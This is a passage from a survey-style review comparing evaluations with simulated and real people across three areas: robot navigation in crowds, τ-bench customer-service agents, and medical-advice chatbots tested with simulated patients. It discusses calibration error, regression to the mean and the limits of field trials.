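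A real robot can also be invisible to a crowd. The cafeteria robot originally had a camera at a height of about 90 centimetres and a laptop on top, and it went almost unnoticed once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers then gave it a bulkier body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and people responded well. In CrowdNav, a single visibility setting applies to every pedestrian in a run, but in the cafeteria visibility depended on the robot's appearance and how crowded the room was.

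### How people change their paths

In *Towards a socially acceptable collision avoidance for a mobile robot*, Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues (2014) fitted a social force model to people avoiding a robot, which the crowd models described earlier lack. In a shopping mall corridor, 14 people each walked nine times towards a robot that came straight at them at 0.7 metres per second. In the fitted model, people react to the robot from farther away than to another person but less strongly at close range. At about a metre, the distance that mattered most in these encounters, the two reactions are almost the same.

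That similarity may not hold more widely. The participants knew that the robot would not swerve, and they always met it head-on and alone. The robot was also about as wide as a person and 1.2 metres tall, unlike the knee-high delivery robots in Seoul.

The researchers compared a planner that used the fitted model to steer the robot with a conventional planner that looks for an efficient path without collisions. They first tried both planners with 25 people who each met the robot head-on. With the fitted model, the robot began to turn aside about 8 metres before meeting the person. With the conventional planner, neither the robot nor the person had changed course after 8 seconds, and the person then did most of the work of avoiding a collision. The average closest distance between them was 0.87 metres with the fitted model and 0.76 metres with the conventional planner.

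Each planner then drove the robot through the mall for two hours. Shiomi and colleagues counted an encounter whenever someone passed within 5 metres of the robot, and two people watched the videos for pedestrians who seemed to feel in danger and suddenly changed speed or direction. This happened in 6 of 168 encounters (3.6%) with the conventional planner and in none of 160 with the fitted model. In one case, the robot turned later than a man expected, and he almost jumped aside. In another, a group parted to let the robot through.

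The conventional planner never caused a collision, so counting collisions would have shown no difference between the two planners. The 3.6% is a rough estimate, for one robot in one mall, of s, the share of encounters in which a robot startles or confuses someone. Each planner had only 27 runs, so the same six incidents could have affected as many as 22% of the conventional planner's runs.

People may also slow down instead of stepping aside. In *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor*, Chen, Jiang and Guo (2018) had a robot move across a one-way stream of pedestrians. The faster the robot moved, the more slowly people walked on average. The researchers' earlier simulations had shown the same trend, but this does not establish that the simulated people would avoid a collision as often as real ones.

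Laboratory studies allow more control over who meets the robot and how. Mavrogiannis, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Distinct Robot Navigation Strategies on Human Behavior*, had 105 participants walk near a robot, three at a time. Measures such as the energy people expend and the smoothness of their paths can show that a robot is making people work to avoid it long before it hits anyone.

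### Comparing simulated and real results

Of these studies, Wang and colleagues' offers the most direct comparison because it tested its planners both in simulation and with people. A four-legged robot had to travel 8 to 10 metres in one indoor and one outdoor scene. People acted out five scripted encounters in each scene, twice for every planner. A trial failed if the robot hit an obstacle, came within 0.3 metres of a person or did not reach its goal.

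The version trained with replay succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, the version trained with Trajectron++ in 15, and a standard controller that treats people as stationary obstacles in 8. The replay version had also done better than the Trajectron++ version in simulation. But if the two were equally good, a difference of at least four successes would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. The researchers did not run trials with real people for the version trained among social force pedestrians, so they did not test the largest difference that the simulations had predicted.

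The failure rates in simulation and in the real trials can't be compared directly. A collision meant contact in simulation, but in the trials coming within 0.3 metres counted as one. The crowds were also different, and people following a script may not react as they otherwise would. Even if everything had matched, 20 trials would have been too few for a useful comparison, because one failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1% to 24%. Counting failures of every kind, the planner trained with replay failed in 7.4% of the video scenes and 18.8% of the Arena runs, both well within that range.

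None of these studies measured collision rates for the same planner in matching simulated and real crowds, using the same definition of a collision. They therefore don't show how much collision rates differ between simulation and reality, or even whether simulation makes robots look safer or more dangerous than they are.

Other recent papers use "real-world" tests for more limited purposes. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) ran a robot in one real scene and in a simulated copy of it, and reported that the robot's behaviour was qualitatively consistent across the two. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) describes one drive through a busy corridor and another through a crowded lobby. In *TASC* (2026), a real robot avoided five virtual pedestrians but could not detect the people actually present. The paper states that this tested the robot's software and controls and was not a sim-to-real evaluation of its navigation.

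*Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, links real-world failures to sensor noise and people hidden from the robot's view, as well as to unmodelled human behaviour. The cafeteria and mall trials used overhead cameras or eight laser scanners to track people, which made them easier for the robot to detect. A robot on an ordinary pavement would not have this equipment.

### What limits field trials

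An operator who stops the robot protects people, but the researchers then cannot see how the encounter would have ended. Some of the people in the cafeteria would have stepped aside at the last moment, so the collision rate without an operator would probably have been well below the rate of emergency stops. Trautman and colleagues add that the operator's presence likely influenced the crowd. Signs on the doors warning about the robot may also have made people more attentive.

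Low speeds make trials safer too, but the results may not apply to a faster robot. The cafeteria robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second. The mall robot could reach 0.75 metres per second and brake at 0.6 metres per second squared, so it needed about half a metre to stop from top speed. A delivery robot travelling at 5 miles per hour and braking at the same rate would need about 4 metres. Moving slowly can also cause failures. Wang and colleagues attribute their best planner's only failure to the robot's speed limit of 0.5 metres per second, which left it too little time to avoid an approaching person.

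A short trial can also miss collisions because they are rare. If a robot hit one person in every 300 encounters, it would have about a one in three chance of getting through the 328 encounters in the mall without a collision. Longer trials would help, but keeping the conditions the same is hard. Han and colleagues point out that people would inevitably respond differently to the first and the last planner tested, and Trautman and colleagues could not control how many people came to lunch.

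People's reactions can also change over longer periods. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* predicts that bystanders' curiosity about unfamiliar robots will fade. A two-hour test among families and sightseers in a mall may therefore give a different result from one among commuters who have passed the same robot every day for a year.

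## Customer-service agents tested with simulated and real customers

Researchers can replace a simulated person with a real one in a chat window without changing anything else, which they can't do on a pavement. Two studies from 2026 did this with τ-bench, the test in which Mei Davis wants to return her water bottle. Both found that simulated customers are more polite than real ones, but they differ on how this affects the agent's score. One found that most simulators make the agent look better than it is, while the other found that simulated customers make it look worse on the hardest tasks.

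### How τ-bench works

Yao and colleagues wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The shop's invented database contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The retail agent has 15 software tools, seven of which change the database, for example by cancelling an order. The airline agent has 13 tools, six of which make changes.

The tools enforce some of the company's rules. If the agent enters a payment method the customer doesn't have, it gets an error message. The agent must apply other rules itself, such as how many bags a passenger can check in for free. In one airline task, a customer with a basic economy ticket to Los Angeles wants to fly to San Francisco instead. The policy forbids changes to such tickets but allows passengers to cancel them within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook.

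When Yao and colleagues withheld the policy from a GPT-4o agent, its success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33% to 11%. On the retail tasks it fell only from 61% to 57%, so the agent could mostly use common sense in place of the policy there.

The customer's instructions specify every choice that could affect the database, so the checking program can score the agent without judging the conversation. But the program also penalizes the agent for the customer's mistakes, as it would if Davis asked for the exchange first.

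Estimates of how often the simulated customer causes the agent to fail vary widely. Yao and colleagues tried four ways of running the simulator, read 50 failed airline conversations for each, and blamed the customer for only one or two. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, had two reviewers read each conversation, and they found errors by the simulated customer in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. The errors made the task impossible for the agent to complete in 13% of all airline conversations and 12% of all retail ones. If an agent failed about 60% of airline tasks, the customer would then account for roughly a fifth of its failures, several times the share Yao and colleagues found. Such errors lower the agent's score, while an unusually helpful customer raises it, so both can distort a measured success rate.

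### A GPT-4o agent and customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the language model that played the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, a GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this 9-point spread may be luck, since each figure averages only three runs. The researchers also could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5 had seen the tasks in training. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) found an even wider spread of 15.2 points when they tested a GPT-5.5 agent with seven simulators.

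Seshadri and colleagues tested the agent with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The participants were in nine groups, divided by country and, within the United States, by dialect and age. Most groups had about 40 members. Each participant worked through four of 18 tasks with the same GPT-4o agent.

The researchers chose the 18 tasks to cover a range of difficulty. They ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. Then they picked three tasks that the agent never solved, three that it solved once, and so on up to three that it solved all five times.

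On the 18 selected tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the US participants and 50% of the time with simulated customers, an overall gap of less than 5 points. The simulated rate is 50% because the researchers took equal numbers of tasks at each level of simulated success from 0% to 100%. The 67.8% success rate for simulated customers covers all 115 tasks, so it is not comparable with the 45.2%.

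The calibration error is much larger, at 15.1 points. It is the average absolute difference between the success rates with simulated and with human customers, taken over groups of tasks:

calibration error = w₁ · |h₁ − s₁| + w₂ · |h₂ − s₂| + …

Here h₁ is the success rate with people on the first group of tasks, s₁ is the rate with simulated customers on the same tasks, and w₁ is the share of the human conversations about those tasks.

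Suppose people hold 100 conversations, 50 about hard tasks, 30 about medium ones and 20 about easy ones. With simulated customers, the agent succeeds on 20% of the hard tasks, 60% of the medium ones and 90% of the easy ones. With people, it succeeds on 35%, 50% and 80%. The differences are 15, 10 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10, or 12.5 points. The overall success rates, weighted in the same way, are 46% and 48.5%. They differ by only 2.5 points because the simulated success rate is too low for hard tasks and too high for the others, and these errors partly cancel.

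Seshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with a simulated customer had been 60%.

### The effect of sorting tasks by five runs

The researchers took the simulated success rates in this comparison from the same five runs they had used to sort the tasks by difficulty. This follows from the average error they give for those two groups, 25.9 points, which is the average of 30.8 − 0 and 60 − 39.0.

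This leads to regression to the mean. Suppose the agent completes a certain task with simulated customers 20% of the time. It has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row, in which case the researchers would put the task in the 0% group. If they reran the task with the same simulator, the agent would still succeed 20% of the time, and the original score would look too low. Likewise, a task with a true success rate of 80% has about a one-in-three chance of a perfect score, which would look too high on a rerun.

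The size of this effect depends on how the true success rates are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks that the agent fails all five times have an average true success rate of 14%, and tasks that it completes all five times average 86%. So even if people behaved exactly like simulated customers, the expected calibration error would be about 9 points, or about 11 with only three tasks in each group. Chance could therefore account for most of the 15.1 points that Seshadri and colleagues reported. It would account for less if the agent nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on the rest.

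Regression to the mean doesn't easily explain the two largest errors. This calculation predicts success rates of 14% on the hardest tasks and about 57% on the tasks in the 60% group, but the rates were 30.8% and 39%. Each group has only three tasks, however, so an unrepresentative selection could have contributed to both errors.

The researchers also reran the 18 tasks with the simulated customer told to use fewer polite phrases. Eleven tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers saw as a sign that difficulty depends on how the simulator behaves. But if true success rates are spread evenly, about 11 tasks would be expected to move even if the instructions had not changed.

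### Differences between dialects

The comparison between groups of people is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the simulated success rates. The US participants were White people who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English and Black people who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table shows the agent's success rate with each group, in per cent, and the calibration error, in points.

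| Age | Success, Standard American | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard American | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6 | 39.4 | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The 11-point gap between the dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among the oldest participants, but that group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

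The simulated customer's success rate of 50% almost exactly matches the average for speakers of Standard American English, but it is more than 10 percentage points above the average for AAVE speakers. A company that tested its agent only with this simulator would not discover that the agent worked less well for customers who speak AAVE.

The cause of the gap is unclear. The two groups wrote messages of nearly the same average length and were about equally polite. But in 39% of the conversations with AAVE speakers, the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, compared with 25% for speakers of Standard American English. The groups also differed in race, and the dialect people say they use every day may not be the one they use when typing to a chatbot.

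Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, differences that were not statistically significant. Seshadri and colleagues also tried giving the simulated customer a local name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants. The researchers sorted the tasks again each time, so some of these changes may also be due to chance.

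### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues used all 165 tasks and a newer agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of US participants each covered the full set, which gave 495 conversations with people. The researchers also ran the full set three times with each of 31 simulators.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The 14-point gap is too large to be luck, even though 77.8% is the highest of 31 results. The agent did worse with four models than with people, and all four had been specially trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models were bad at following complicated instructions, not because they were realistic.

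The researchers counted how often certain features appeared in the customers' messages. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, differed from people as follows.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

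In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three messages, and the person took eight. Some simulators also volunteer more information than people do. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, averaged 4.8 details per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people.

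People were also blunter when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for its own confusion and told the agent to add three bags to the booking, even though the agent had just described it as a trip between two other cities. These examples don't show how often such reactions occur. The researchers counted complaints and changes of approach by searching for words throughout each conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

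Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". That is plausible, since an agent that receives every detail at the start has less to ask for and less to misunderstand. But they did not vary the simulated customers' habits one at a time, so the study doesn't show which habits raise the success rate. Volunteering information may matter less than it seems, since Jain and Sandhu found that it had little effect on success.

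### The User-Sim Index

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores out of 100 into a User-Sim Index. Four of the scores measure how closely a simulator matches people in how they communicate, give information, ask for clarification and react to errors. For each habit, the researchers doubled the smaller of the simulator's and people's rates and divided by the sum of the two. GPT-4o's politeness scores 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or 48 out of 100, and its use of very short messages scores 7.

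The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in points. The sixth measures how closely simulators' answers to a survey about the agent agree with people's answers to the same survey. The index is the average of all six scores. The table shows the index and some of its components for selected simulators. The first row compares different groups of people with one another.

| Customer | User-Sim Index | Communication style | Reaction to errors | Calibration error (points) |
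|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 87.4 | 93.5 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 87.6 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 47.3 | 88.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 31.5 | 72.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | 39.9 | 59.9 | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 26.4 | 48.9 | 8.1 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of the 31 simulators but is still almost 17 points below people. Like the other simulators in the table, it scores lowest on communication style.

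A simulated customer can score high on the index and still give an inaccurate success rate, because calibration error makes up only a sixth of the index. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although its calibration error is about four times as large. Claude writes very little like a real customer, but the agent's success rates with Claude differed from its rates with people only about as much as its rates with two groups of people differed from each other. A developer who mainly wants to know how often an agent will succeed should therefore check the calibration error separately.

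The comparison between groups of people also shows how much error to expect from chance. Each group held only one conversation per task, so their results would differ somewhat even if they behaved the same way. Seshadri and colleagues had no such baseline. Zhou and colleagues also sorted the tasks by the agent's average success rate across all the simulators, so a lucky or unlucky run with one simulator hardly affected the sorting. With this method, GPT-4o, the simulator that Seshadri and colleagues compared with people, had a calibration error only 1.5 points higher than the error between groups of people. This is another reason to suspect that the 15.1 points in the earlier comparison partly reflect the sorting, although the agents and tasks also differed.

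The behavioural gap is harder to dismiss. Simple instructions may not close it, because a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to act more like a real customer lowered its index.

### Where the two studies differ

The studies agree on politeness. Seshadri and colleagues found polite expressions in 39% of the simulated customer's messages and 20% of people's. Message length differed little in their study, averaging 13.4 words for the simulated customer and between 11 and 15 for the various groups of people. This is consistent with the finding that people write many very short messages, because someone who writes 3 words and then 22 has almost the same average as someone who always writes 12 or 13.

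The success rates of 45.2% and 63.6% with people come from different agents and tasks, so they don't show that one group of participants was harder to serve. The gaps between simulated and real customers are also difficult to compare, because Seshadri and colleagues compared one simulator with people on 18 retail tasks, while the 77.8% in the other study is the highest figure from 31 simulators. An average gap of 5 points for one simulator is compatible with a maximum gap of 14 points among many.

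Neither study shows whether simulated customers would rank two agents in the wrong order, because people talked to only one agent in each. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulators. The simulators ranked in largely the same order on the index, but no people talked to the Gemini agent. Existing checks on simulators may also miss this problem. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated user gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three evaluation methods detected it.

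### People playing customers

The human participants in both studies were also playing a part, with no real water bottle to return and no money to lose. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty, and judged who was at fault in each.

| Cause of failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
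| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

They argue that testing with simulated customers puts too much emphasis on the agent's errors and hides the misunderstandings that arise with real users. But some of the people's errors may come from the role-playing. A participant who misreads the instructions and orders the wrong lamp will fail the task even if the agent does exactly what they ask, whereas a real customer who wanted that lamp would be satisfied. The success rate with role-players may therefore be lower than with real customers.

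The way Zhou and colleagues selected conversations could have the opposite effect. They used GPT-5 to check whether participants had played their parts well enough and kept only the conversations that passed. This removes people who weren't trying, but it may also remove some who were confused in the way real customers often are. In a sample of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers considered acceptable.

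Role-playing also leaves out customers who lose interest. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that a participant told to buy a flight never genuinely decides not to. The omission matters more when a sales agent is trying to persuade someone than when a customer is returning a faulty air purifier.

### Customers who disagree with the score

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participants whether the agent had completed their task. They said yes in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench counted as failures. In a third of the runs τ-bench counted as successes, they said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded.

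One possible reason is that the agent solved the problem in a reasonable way that the task's author did not foresee. Other researchers have found faults in some of the tasks and their scoring. A customer may also be unable to see what went wrong. A customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids, for example, will probably be happy. If the agent correctly refuses the refund, τ-bench records a success, but the customer still leaves without the refund.

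*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a similar mismatch from live chats between people and agents on retail and airline tasks. One agent succeeded in only 29.5% of its chats by the official check, but participants believed it had completed the task in 56.0%.

Having the simulated customer rate the agent doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey in Zhou and colleagues' study, its ratings of the agent's overall performance were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, and its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55%. But it was slightly less likely than people to say that the agent had completed the task.

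### From task success to safety

In τ-bench, an agent scores zero on a task for a harmless mistake, such as forgetting to mention a price, as well as for a serious one, such as canceling the wrong flight. The overall success rate is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent does damage.

Seshadri and colleagues' breakdown of errors is more useful here. The agent took an unnecessary action in 5.6% of conversations with the simulated customer, compared with 7.6% to 13.3% with the various groups of real people. It omitted required information or gave it incorrectly in 31.4% of conversations with the simulated customer, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% with real people. The simulator therefore overstated the agent's information errors and understated its unnecessary actions. Of the two, only unnecessary actions change a customer's order, but the evidence on them is thin. If the 5.6% figure comes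 from the five sorting runs, it represents only 5 of 90 conversations.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* measured something similar by asking participants. They reported that the agent with the 29.5% success rate did something the customer didn't want in 18.6% of its chats. That figure includes only what they noticed. Neither their answers nor the database check reliably reveals every breach of the rules, such as a return processed without the customer's confirmation.

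Simulated customers can make the measured rate of such errors too low or too high. A customer who supplies every detail makes the agent look safer than it is, because the agent has fewer chances to pick the wrong order. The agent can also look more dangerous than it is if the customer apologises and carries on when the agent opens the wrong booking, since a real person might have stopped the mistake. Neither study measured the two effects separately, so the 14-point gap in success rates can't be used to correct a safety score.

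An agent did almost as well on the retail tasks without the shop's policy as with it, so a high retail score is weak evidence that an agent will obey rules. The airline tasks are a better test of that. In both domains, participants followed the researchers' instructions, so the studies don't show how an agent would handle customers who devise their own ways to get a refund they aren't entitled to.

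Serious errors are also likely to be rarer than ordinary failures. If an agent took no harmful actions in all 495 of Zhou and colleagues' conversations with people, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 165 conversations (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a company handling 10,000 conversations a day would have about 60 harmful actions daily.

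## Simulated patients and a randomised study of medical advice

A chatbot that gives medical advice can only make suggestions, so the outcome also depends on what people tell it and what they do with its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK and then with simulated patients. The simulated patients did better than the people, and their results poorly predicted which medical problems people would get wrong.

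### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and a cold. They revised each one until they all agreed which of five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, was best. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

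The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Most participants worked through two scenarios, and each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions that led them to it. Naming any condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

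The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. They then had GPT-4o play the patient, ten times for each combination of scenario and model. GPT-4o received the scenario and the same two questions, and consulted the model being tested before answering.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
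| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Adding a simulated patient changed the models' score for choosing a course of action by one point, while adding a real person lowered it by at least 12. The models' 94.9% score for naming conditions may exaggerate what they can do, because a long list of conditions is more likely to include a correct one, and people listed only 1.33 on average. This problem doesn't affect the course-of-action scores, because everyone gave a single answer.

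The control group, which had no chatbot, named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. This was more often than people with a chatbot, though the two groups chose the right course of action about equally often. A developer who had only the simulated patients' 60.7% to compare with the control group's 47% would have concluded that the chatbots helped.

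### Which scenarios went wrong

Errors that vary from one scenario to the next are a bigger problem than a difference in averages. If simulated patients always scored 15 points higher than people, developers could subtract 15. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that people choose the right course of action for 30% of dangerous headaches and 60% of kidney stones, while simulated patients do so for 100% and 0%. The averages are close, at 45% and 50%, but developers relying on the simulation would work on the chatbot's advice about kidney stones and not about headaches, where people do worse.

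To check for this, Bean and colleagues plotted people's success rate in each scenario against the simulated patients' rate and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 30 points easier for simulated patients was also, on average, 30 points easier for people. With a slope of 0.33, it would be only 10 points easier for people. The table shows the slopes with their 95% margins of error.

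| Model giving advice | Course of action | Relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For relevant conditions, the simulated results had no visible relationship with the human ones. However, each line is based on only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide enough to allow a moderate relationship in some cases.

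The slopes for the course of action need more care. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patients were right either all ten times or never. When nearly every simulated result is 0% or 100%, the slope is roughly the difference between people's success rates in those two groups of scenarios. With GPT-4o, people were right about 33 percentage points more often in the scenarios that simulated patients always got right than in those they always got wrong. That is useful information. A slope near 1 would have required people to be all right or all wrong too, so part of the shortfall comes from the simulated patients' lack of variety and not from putting the scenarios in the wrong order. (The slope also matters for deciding how much weight to give simulated results alongside a small human trial.)

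Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. But the small number of runs doesn't explain the pattern. A simulated patient with a 60% chance of choosing correctly would be right every time in only about one in 165 sets of ten runs. In most combinations, the simulated patients must have been almost always right or almost always wrong.

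Two human participants given the same scenario received opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A simulated patient that always mentions the sudden onset will never receive the advice to lie down.

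### Where people's conversations failed

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 94.9% when given the full scenario. People then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The larger drop therefore came between the model mentioning a relevant condition and the person naming one.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of scenario and model. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. Someone with the gallstones scenario, for example, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several participants mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One deliberately held back information to test the model's suggestions.

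The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants noticed that a conversation had gone wrong and redirected it.

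People had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that people put in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so they did little better than they would have by picking from the suggestions at random. Two participants seemed to have judged the model as they would a person. One of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

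The simulated patients could have scored much higher than people just by taking up more of the models' correct suggestions, even if they described their symptoms no better. If people had repeated every relevant condition that the models mentioned, they would have scored 66% to 73%, which is more than the simulated patients' 60.7%. A designer who made simulated patients describe their symptoms more vaguely, but left them equally willing to accept advice, might therefore fix only the smaller of the two problems.

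### Limits of the comparison

The study used models from 2024, and today's are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear whether people using them would benefit. The human data gives some reason to doubt that they would. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions on its own, but it was the most likely to mention a relevant one to the people using it, though the margins of error overlap.

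The simulated patients all followed one short prompt. It told GPT-4o that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. It did not tell the model to forget details, play down the pain or distrust the answer. The poor match with real people is therefore evidence against this simulator, which followed common practice at the time, but not against every possible simulator.

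The participants were also playing a part, for which they were paid £2.25. They read about symptoms they didn't have and felt none of the stress of a real emergency. A person in pain might try harder or panic, and could also answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether it hurts to press on a particular spot. The success rates among people who are really ill could therefore be higher or lower.

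### Other trials with people

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* describes a separate randomised trial in which people judged how urgently a case needed care, first alone and then with help. Using ChatGPT left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. With Ada, a symptom-assessment app, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Even when Ada's advice was correct, people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one in only 37% of cases. To reproduce this, simulated patients would often have to stay wrong after getting correct advice.

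In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied 13,917 people with real symptoms, who each talked through the Fitbit app to one of five agents built on Google's Gemini. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers compared each agent's list of five possible diagnoses with the diagnoses participants said they had received from a clinician. The interviewing agents were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led agent.

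This supports the finding that people leave out important details, and it suggests a remedy. But Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list, not what the user concluded from it or did next. They attribute the poor results in the UK trial largely to incomplete or misleading information from participants, although most of the loss came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition. Better interviewing might not prevent that. Neither trial included simulated patients, so they can't show how well simulation predicts what people do.

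### A simulator that resembled physicians

*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about simulated patients. The researchers tested language models that question a patient and choose the right hospital department, a common task in China, where patients often go straight to a specialist. Three physicians played patients, and the researchers compared their conversations with those of several simulators. GPT-4o came closest to the physicians on all four measures. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-Chat as the simulated patient, the tested models' accuracy followed much the same trends, which they took as evidence that their method was reliable.

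The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. A physician playing a patient knows which symptoms matter, which laypeople often don't know. In another part of the same study, doctors picked the right department from a written conversation 87% of the time, compared with 55% for laypeople. A simulator that resembles a physician may therefore give the details that half of the sampled UK participants left out of their first message. The agreement between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat comes only from swapping one simulator for another, and both may be unusually forthcoming.

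The tasks also differ. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the model chooses the department, so the largest source of failure in the UK trial, people ignoring the correct answer, could not occur. A simulated patient may be good enough for testing whether a chatbot asks useful questions but still be a poor guide to whether people act on its advice.

Simulated patients can also be judged against professional actors. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared language models with actors trained to play patients with respiratory problems. Some models came close to the actors in content, but most tied their replies too tightly to what the clinician had just said. They also differed from the actors in style and emotion.

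### Less forthcoming simulated patients

Oversharing and a lack of variety are the most common problems with simulated patients, according to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026). Several groups have tried to fix them. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) modifies an existing simulator, PatientSim, so that its patients describe their current symptoms less precisely. Articulate patients may offer their own diagnosis instead of their symptoms, and talkative ones obscure the gaps in their accounts with irrelevant detail. Clinicians found the modified patients more realistic.

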